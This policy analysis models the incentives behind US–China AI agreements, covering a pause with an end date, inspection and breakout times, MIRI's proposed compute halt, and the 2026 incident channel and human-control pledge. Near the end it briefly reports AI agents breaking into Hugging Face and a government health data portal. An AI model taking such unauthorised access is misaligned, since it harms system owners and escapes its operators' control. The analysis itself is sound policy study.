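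Fighting is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 in total, and life after the shift is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The value V of the agreement is this year's 0.5 plus the discounted value of what may follow:

V = 0.5 + 0.9[(1 − h)V + 2h].

The state is indifferent when V = 4, which gives h = 0.1/1.8. It prefers the agreement if the yearly chance of the shift is below about 5.6%. If the state would get only 0.05 a year after the shift, this limit falls to about 3.2%.

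More generally, if a state gets w a year by fighting, a under the agreement and s after the shift, it prefers the agreement when

**h < (1 − δ)(a − w) / [δ(w − s)].**

| Yearly payoff from fighting now | Limit if the state gets 0.2 after the shift | Limit if it gets 0.05 after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | any | 89% |

A 5.6% yearly chance adds up to about 44% over ten years, so these limits are higher than one might expect. The state accepts this because it gets the better years first. For a more patient state, with a discount factor of 0.95, the 5.6% limit falls to 2.6%.

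Inspection helps if it leaves the state time to act. If inspectors detect three out of four attempted shifts early enough for the state to fight on its original terms, only the fourth is a danger, so the state can accept a yearly chance of an attempt of about 22% instead of 5.6%. The state can also raise s without anyone else's consent, for instance by protecting its nuclear forces, which makes an imperfect agreement easier to accept.

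### A pause with an end date

Governments might find a two-year pause easier to accept than an open-ended one, but a known end date gives them a reason to cheat, as a known last round does in a repeated game. Suppose each state gains 1 from every month of the pause, and a state that secretly restarts its programme gets a head start worth 6. Its rival notices after a month and restarts too. With a year left, a state that cheated would gain 6 but lose 11 from the remaining months of the pause, so it waits. In the last six months, it would lose at most 5, so it gains more by cheating. Each state can foresee this and has a reason to restart before the other does, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier month, back to the start of the pause.

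Real governments may not reason so far ahead, but they would still have a reason to prepare in secret for the agreement's end. Scher and colleagues avoid a fixed date by proposing an agreement of unlimited duration, which governments might lift once researchers had several years of success in solving alignment problems. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) They think a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

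If the parties want a fixed term, they can keep the inspectors in place after it ends and raise the limits together. Restarting early then gives little or no head start, so each party has less reason to do it.

### Four questions to ask of a proposal

These results suggest a procedure for judging any proposed agreement:

1. What would a cheat gain?
2. How soon would the others see the cheating?
3. What could they still do at that point?
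4. Would the agreement have been useful if it later ended?

An agreement that limits AI development can survive considerable distrust if the other side has time to discover a breakout and stop it. If discovery takes three months and stopping it takes another four, the other side can stop a breakout that takes twelve months, but not one that takes six. Agreements that limit no one's power are easier to judge, because a breach usually leaves the other side about as strong as before.

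**An incident channel** needs little trust. A government could keep an incident secret, and may be most tempted to when the incident would reveal how capable its AI has become. It could also blame a deliberate attack on a runaway AI agent. The other side might discover the lie late or never, but it keeps its own sensors, spies and armed forces, and it can treat each alert as a claim to check. If the channel closed after five years, the earlier warnings would still have been useful. The governments can also keep the channel separate from their harder disputes. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the American proposal left out export controls on chips.

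Violations of an agreement on **human control of nuclear decisions** would be hard to detect. A satellite can't show whether a person or a program would order a launch, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its command system. Trump and Xi have also made a broader pledge to keep humans involved in major military operations, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. A person who has five minutes to decide and sees only what an AI system shows might approve whatever it recommends and still satisfy the wording.

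The nuclear rule can nevertheless last without inspection, because breaking it saves only a few minutes and makes an accidental launch more likely. If one side broke the rule, the other could still retaliate, and every year in which both had followed it would have been safer. But the weaker state could have less reason to follow the rule as the leader's advantage grew, since automated launch may appeal to states that are falling behind.

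**An exchange of testing methods** is harder to judge, because a state can't take back what it has taught. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A state that cheated would collect the other's methods while withholding its own best ones. The other state might not notice for years, and could then only stop sharing.

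How much this matters depends on the method. A test that shows whether a model deceives its users helps the recipient make its own models safer but does little else for it. Methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities are more sensitive. Scher and colleagues expect that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. If the governments choose what to share with this in mind, the exchange remains useful after it ends, since both sides keep what they learned.

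### The proposed halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much more demanding agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public in 2025. The coalition would also ban research aimed at superintelligence. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

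A party that cheated could gain a decisive advantage, so breakout time matters more here than in the other cases. If we assume, as a rough figure, that each H100 completes 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. A hidden site with 10,000 would pass it in little more than a day and reach a hundred times that level in about four months. A run could pass the limit without producing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be.

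Satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips because it is large, needs its own electrical substation and gives off a lot of heat. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that none conceals a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work. Governments could interview them and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people looking for a radically different method on ordinary hardware might escape notice.

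The inspection rules also have a weakness. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so as drafted each could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, a problem similar to the 1946 dispute over the veto. Each government would also run its own verification effort, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but suspicion is a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power.

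The draft allows for such an attack. If sanctions failed, a party could sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence, and the others would agree not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. It is hard to believe that a great power would keep that agreement while its own data centres were under attack. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout might be too quick because their plan leaves existing chips in use. Getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI, so the proposal keeps the chips and relies on verification and political will.

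A state could leave with twelve months' notice, and during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions, so a powerful state might refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as placing important AI facilities in third countries or installing switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's chips. A switch would give the victim of a breach a response short of bombing. But it would also let either side cripple the other's AI industry at the start of a crisis, so each might want to use it first.

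If the halt ended after ten years, the world would have had that time to work on controlling AI, but the United States would have given up its lead, which Scher and colleagues count as one of the drawbacks. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that if only those two countries paused, they might have a couple of years before others did.

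The halt may be a counterexample to premise 8, the claim that every agreement worth having depends on restraint after victory, because it would keep any state from becoming dominant. But the parties would have to detect and stop a breakout in time. That looks possible while dangerous models require thousands of chips, and it becomes less likely each year that algorithms improve.

### Whether easy agreements are worth having

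The agreements that need the least trust also do the least to slow the race. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the pledge on military AI had nothing to do with competition. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in the same week. In the yearly-chance example, an incident channel does not change h, the yearly chance of a decisive shift. If h was 8% before the channel was set up, the declining state still has reason to fight.

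But rivals can also start a war by accident while they race. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 2% chance that one side mistakes an AI incident for an attack and a war follows. The chance of such a war over twenty years would be about 33%. If a working communication channel halved the yearly risk, that would fall to about 18%, even if both sides raced as hard as before. This benefit doesn't depend on either side having good intentions after it wins.

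False comfort is a more serious problem, because a government might point to its hotline as proof that it had dealt with the dangers of AI. It is hard to know how often this happens. Trump agreed to the alert system while saying that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, but he might have been just as reluctant without it. A practical test is whether anyone would drop a precaution because of the agreement. A state that joins an incident channel can keep all its submarines, decoys and safety rules.

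By this test, more ambitious agreements are more dangerous. A state that honours a halt gives up its own programme, so it suffers badly if it trusts weak inspections. In the yearly-chance example, suppose the state would get 0.05 a year after a shift, and it believes the yearly chance of a shift is 3% when it is really 8%. It accepts an agreement that it thinks is worth slightly more than fighting, which is worth 4, but the agreement is really worth about 3.1.

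Scher and colleagues propose reaching their halt in stages. The two governments would begin with joint declarations and start tracking chips. They would then set up secure channels, confidentially disclose their most important AI systems to each other once a year, and give notice of large training runs. Next they would test ways of verifying how chips are used, and only then accept binding limits. The lists of chips, the trained inspectors and the tested instruments would remain useful even if a less friendly government took over.

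Moving slowly could make violations harder to find. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls to a third of its previous level each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years. Inspectors would then have to find something the size of an ordinary office's server room.

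## Apply the tests to the United States and China in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers of AI while openly competing to lead in it. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The term covers AI in general, including systems already on sale, so an American official who talks about winning the SI race may mean only that the United States should stay ahead in AI.

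### What the governments announced

The US and Chinese delegations discussed AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported plans for a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the best models. Treasury Secretary Bessent thought the Chinese were interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

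The firmest results came from Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results, so there is little doubt about what the two sides agreed to set up. Xinhua kept the old name for the technology, however, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

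It is much less clear what they have to do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, couldn't establish which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials still hadn't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In a speech a week earlier, Bessent had said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.

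Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, according to that account, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the account.

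The best-known result of the meeting comes from a television interview on 20 November, in which Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it applies to AI in general, so it doesn't confirm a pledge about armed forces.

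Bessent also described the pledge in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

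Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda is trade, including the tariff cuts the two countries have proposed and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. They could also discuss AI guardrails, but the summit is unlikely to produce wider rules. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

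### What they did not agree

Neither government announced a limit on the capabilities of AI systems or on the computing power used to train them. According to VOA, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI at the Shenzhen summit. His guardrails need not contradict this, since two countries could agree on light rules without a global regulator. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

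The governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China's foreign ministry repeated after the September summit that it wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Competition over chips intensified during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The best American AI chip that Chinese companies can buy is still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model that requires a licence.

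The chip rules didn't break the September agreements, because the American proposal for an alert system had left out export controls. The rules also didn't stop Xi from welcoming Trump two days later or calling for more cooperation on AI safety. This is modest evidence that the two countries can keep talking about incidents while they fight over chips, though the channel has not yet been through a serious crisis.

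Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations and former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA reports him arguing that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks the dialogue could help the governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

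The Shenzhen meeting so far fits McGuire's view. It produced an unwritten understanding about military decisions and guardrails that nobody has defined. If those guardrails eventually bind the leading laboratories, McGuire's estimate will have been too low. His explanation also differs from the argument about promises, because a government that expects to catch up has a reason to refuse a freeze on AI development even if it could enforce the deal in full.

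### What the leaders expect from winning

Applying the tests means separating each government's documented statements and actions from its beliefs, which observers mostly have to infer.

Trump told reporters on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported the remark and his view that the United States was first and China second. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and in June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a page from the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

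These remarks show a strong desire to lead, but they are weak evidence that either Trump or Bessent expects the winner to dominate everyone permanently. Trump was measuring the stakes in dollars that week, and Bessent said the United States should stay ahead to defend against cyberattacks. The United States also lets China, its main rival, buy H200 chips, which would be strange if it thought the loser would be powerless forever. But Trump may think that older chips won't let China catch up, and he says China will make its own if Americans don't sell any.

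After the September summit, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was describing the whole relationship, so the remark doesn't establish that Beijing fears an American AI monopoly. China seems to be acting more as if it expects a long competition than as if this were its last chance. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind.

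Premise 4 of the argument, that the rivals believe a dominant state would break its promises, is therefore undocumented for both governments. In the earlier example, a state considering a limited attack needed to think there was at least a 29% chance that its rival could later win easily. Nobody can tell from these statements whether Beijing's estimate is above or below 29%.

### Which dangers they share

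Both governments have publicly acknowledged shared dangers. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and draw on each other's strengths "rather than guard against each other", as Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* paraphrased him. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

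These dangers call for different remedies. A government can keep its best models away from terrorists by guarding them well, without slowing development. It has a reason to slow down only if it thinks its own project adds to the danger. Uncontrollable agents could provide that reason, but a good warning system might contain the incidents under discussion so far. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger for an alert would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

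Trump's view seems to have shifted a little. In September CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. In November he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said it might be "too super". He was also under pressure over technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The outages may explain why he wanted guardrails, but they don't show that he takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

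If "almost completely good" means something like a 1% risk, then by the reasoning in the earlier two-racer example, he has little reason to hold back unless he considers catastrophe vastly worse than losing. The 1% is only a guess at what he believes. Xi has been more consistent about human control, but we can also only infer whether he thinks a Chinese project could cause a catastrophe.

### What the wider relationship is worth

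The United States and China have well-documented economic ties. The two governments have recommended better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China plans to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The United States also wants Chinese rare earth exports to return to normal levels. Bessent wants to reduce the risks of this trade without ending it.

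China's most immediate leverage comes from critical minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the paper that Beijing should not reimpose its controls on rare earths, because that would end the trade truce. Both countries therefore have something to lose if the truce collapses now.

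These stakes are too small to explain restraint over a prize as large as Trump describes. Even if the tariff deal were worth the full value of the goods on both sides, a large overestimate, that would be $60 billion, or 6% of $1 trillion. The trade figures help explain why neither government wants a crisis this winter, but they are little evidence of how either would behave once dominant.

The relationship also depends heavily on two people. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi there would be no problems while the two of them were in charge, and Wang has called exchanges between the two leaders the most valuable strategic asset in the relationship. Trump has two years left in office, and the next president will not have given Xi that assurance. Patell and Guest's worry that a government's aims may change before the advantage arrives therefore applies here.

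### What else each side can do

The United States is racing, and it is also trying to slow China down. The chip rules serve this aim, and Trump also says he won't let American companies build data centres abroad. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. This fits what American officials say. If Cui is right, they would find a limit on development unattractive even if China were certain to comply.

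China can develop its own chips, rent computing power where the rules still allow it, or restrict minerals in return. All three options are documented, and none requires China to finish first or attack American laboratories, so premise 6 leaves out much of what China is doing. Neither government publicly raised the possibility of sabotage at these meetings, but that is weak evidence that they aren't considering it, since a government planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce it.

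Export controls resemble the small demands in Fearon's model. Garcia Herrero describes a "spiral of additional export controls" that China needs to stop, yet each new rule has so far harmed China less than a rupture would. Beijing may therefore accept a series of rules that it would never have accepted all at once. It could also decide at some point that the next rule would leave it permanently behind, but whether or when that would happen is a guess.

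### What a breach would gain

The earlier test of a proposal starts with what a cheat would gain. The public commitments below are documented, while the gains are inferred.

| Arrangement | What the governments have publicly committed to | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Having a channel, with no public list of incidents to report | Secrecy about an embarrassing accident |
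| Dialogue | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Knowledge of the other side's concerns and perhaps its testing methods |
| Human involvement in military decisions | An oral understanding, by Bessent's account | Faster decisions in combat |
| Joint guardrails | An intention to create some | Nothing yet, because there are no rules to break |

The incident channel as it stands gives either government little to breach, because neither has publicly promised to report anything in particular. Triolo thinks both would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Without the domestic rules, Washington might not learn of an accident in time to warn Beijing, even if it wanted to.

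A working channel could still correct dangerous mistakes about who was responsible for an attack. Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. But nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face this year, and Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick American explanation might prevent retaliation, and Beijing would be no worse off for hearing it even if it didn't believe it.

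The temptation is greatest in the military case. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. On 30 September the American war secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Both countries are investing in the speed they would gain from a breach, though more autonomous weapons don't necessarily violate the understanding, since people might still approve the major operations. Neither country can easily check who made a decision inside the other's command system.

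Liao also worries that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Either government could then break its word without choosing to. A written list of the decisions reserved for humans would at least give officers a rule to follow.

### What could explain the missing limits

The 2026 agreements contradict the broad claim that states competing for AI supremacy can't agree on anything. They don't test the narrower claim that a limit on AI development would fail, because the announced results of the 2026 meetings don't require either country to give up any chips or training runs. A test would need an agreement like the Washington Naval Treaty, under which the leader gave something up and a country could gain by cheating.

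The absence of limits doesn't confirm the argument about promises either. Trump objected that regulation would destroy value and threaten the American lead, not that China would cheat. His administration also resists global rules on principle, and China may not want to freeze its position in second place. Any of these ordinary political reasons could block a treaty even between states that trusted each other completely.

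The commitment problem could still be an obstacle. The failed talks of 1946 left a record of distrust between Washington and Moscow, but the public accounts of the 2026 meetings contain no comparable proposals or disputes. Perhaps neither government wants a limit, or perhaps a limit seems too obviously unenforceable to propose, like the Russian promise of restraint in Fearon's account of 1914.

An offer of strong verification would help distinguish the two explanations. A government that refuses limits because it expects cheating should become more interested in them if it can inspect the other side's data centres. A government that simply wants to win would probably find other objections. The offer would have to be serious, since either government could agree to discuss inspections for years without allowing any.

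American politics could also change the answer before diplomacy does. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls, which would make Beijing less cooperative. Some Democrats also want to restrain American laboratories. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans staying in control of a vastly smarter AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress took up her proposal, the United States would first have to decide whether it wanted a limit at all, then whether it could rely on China to accept one.
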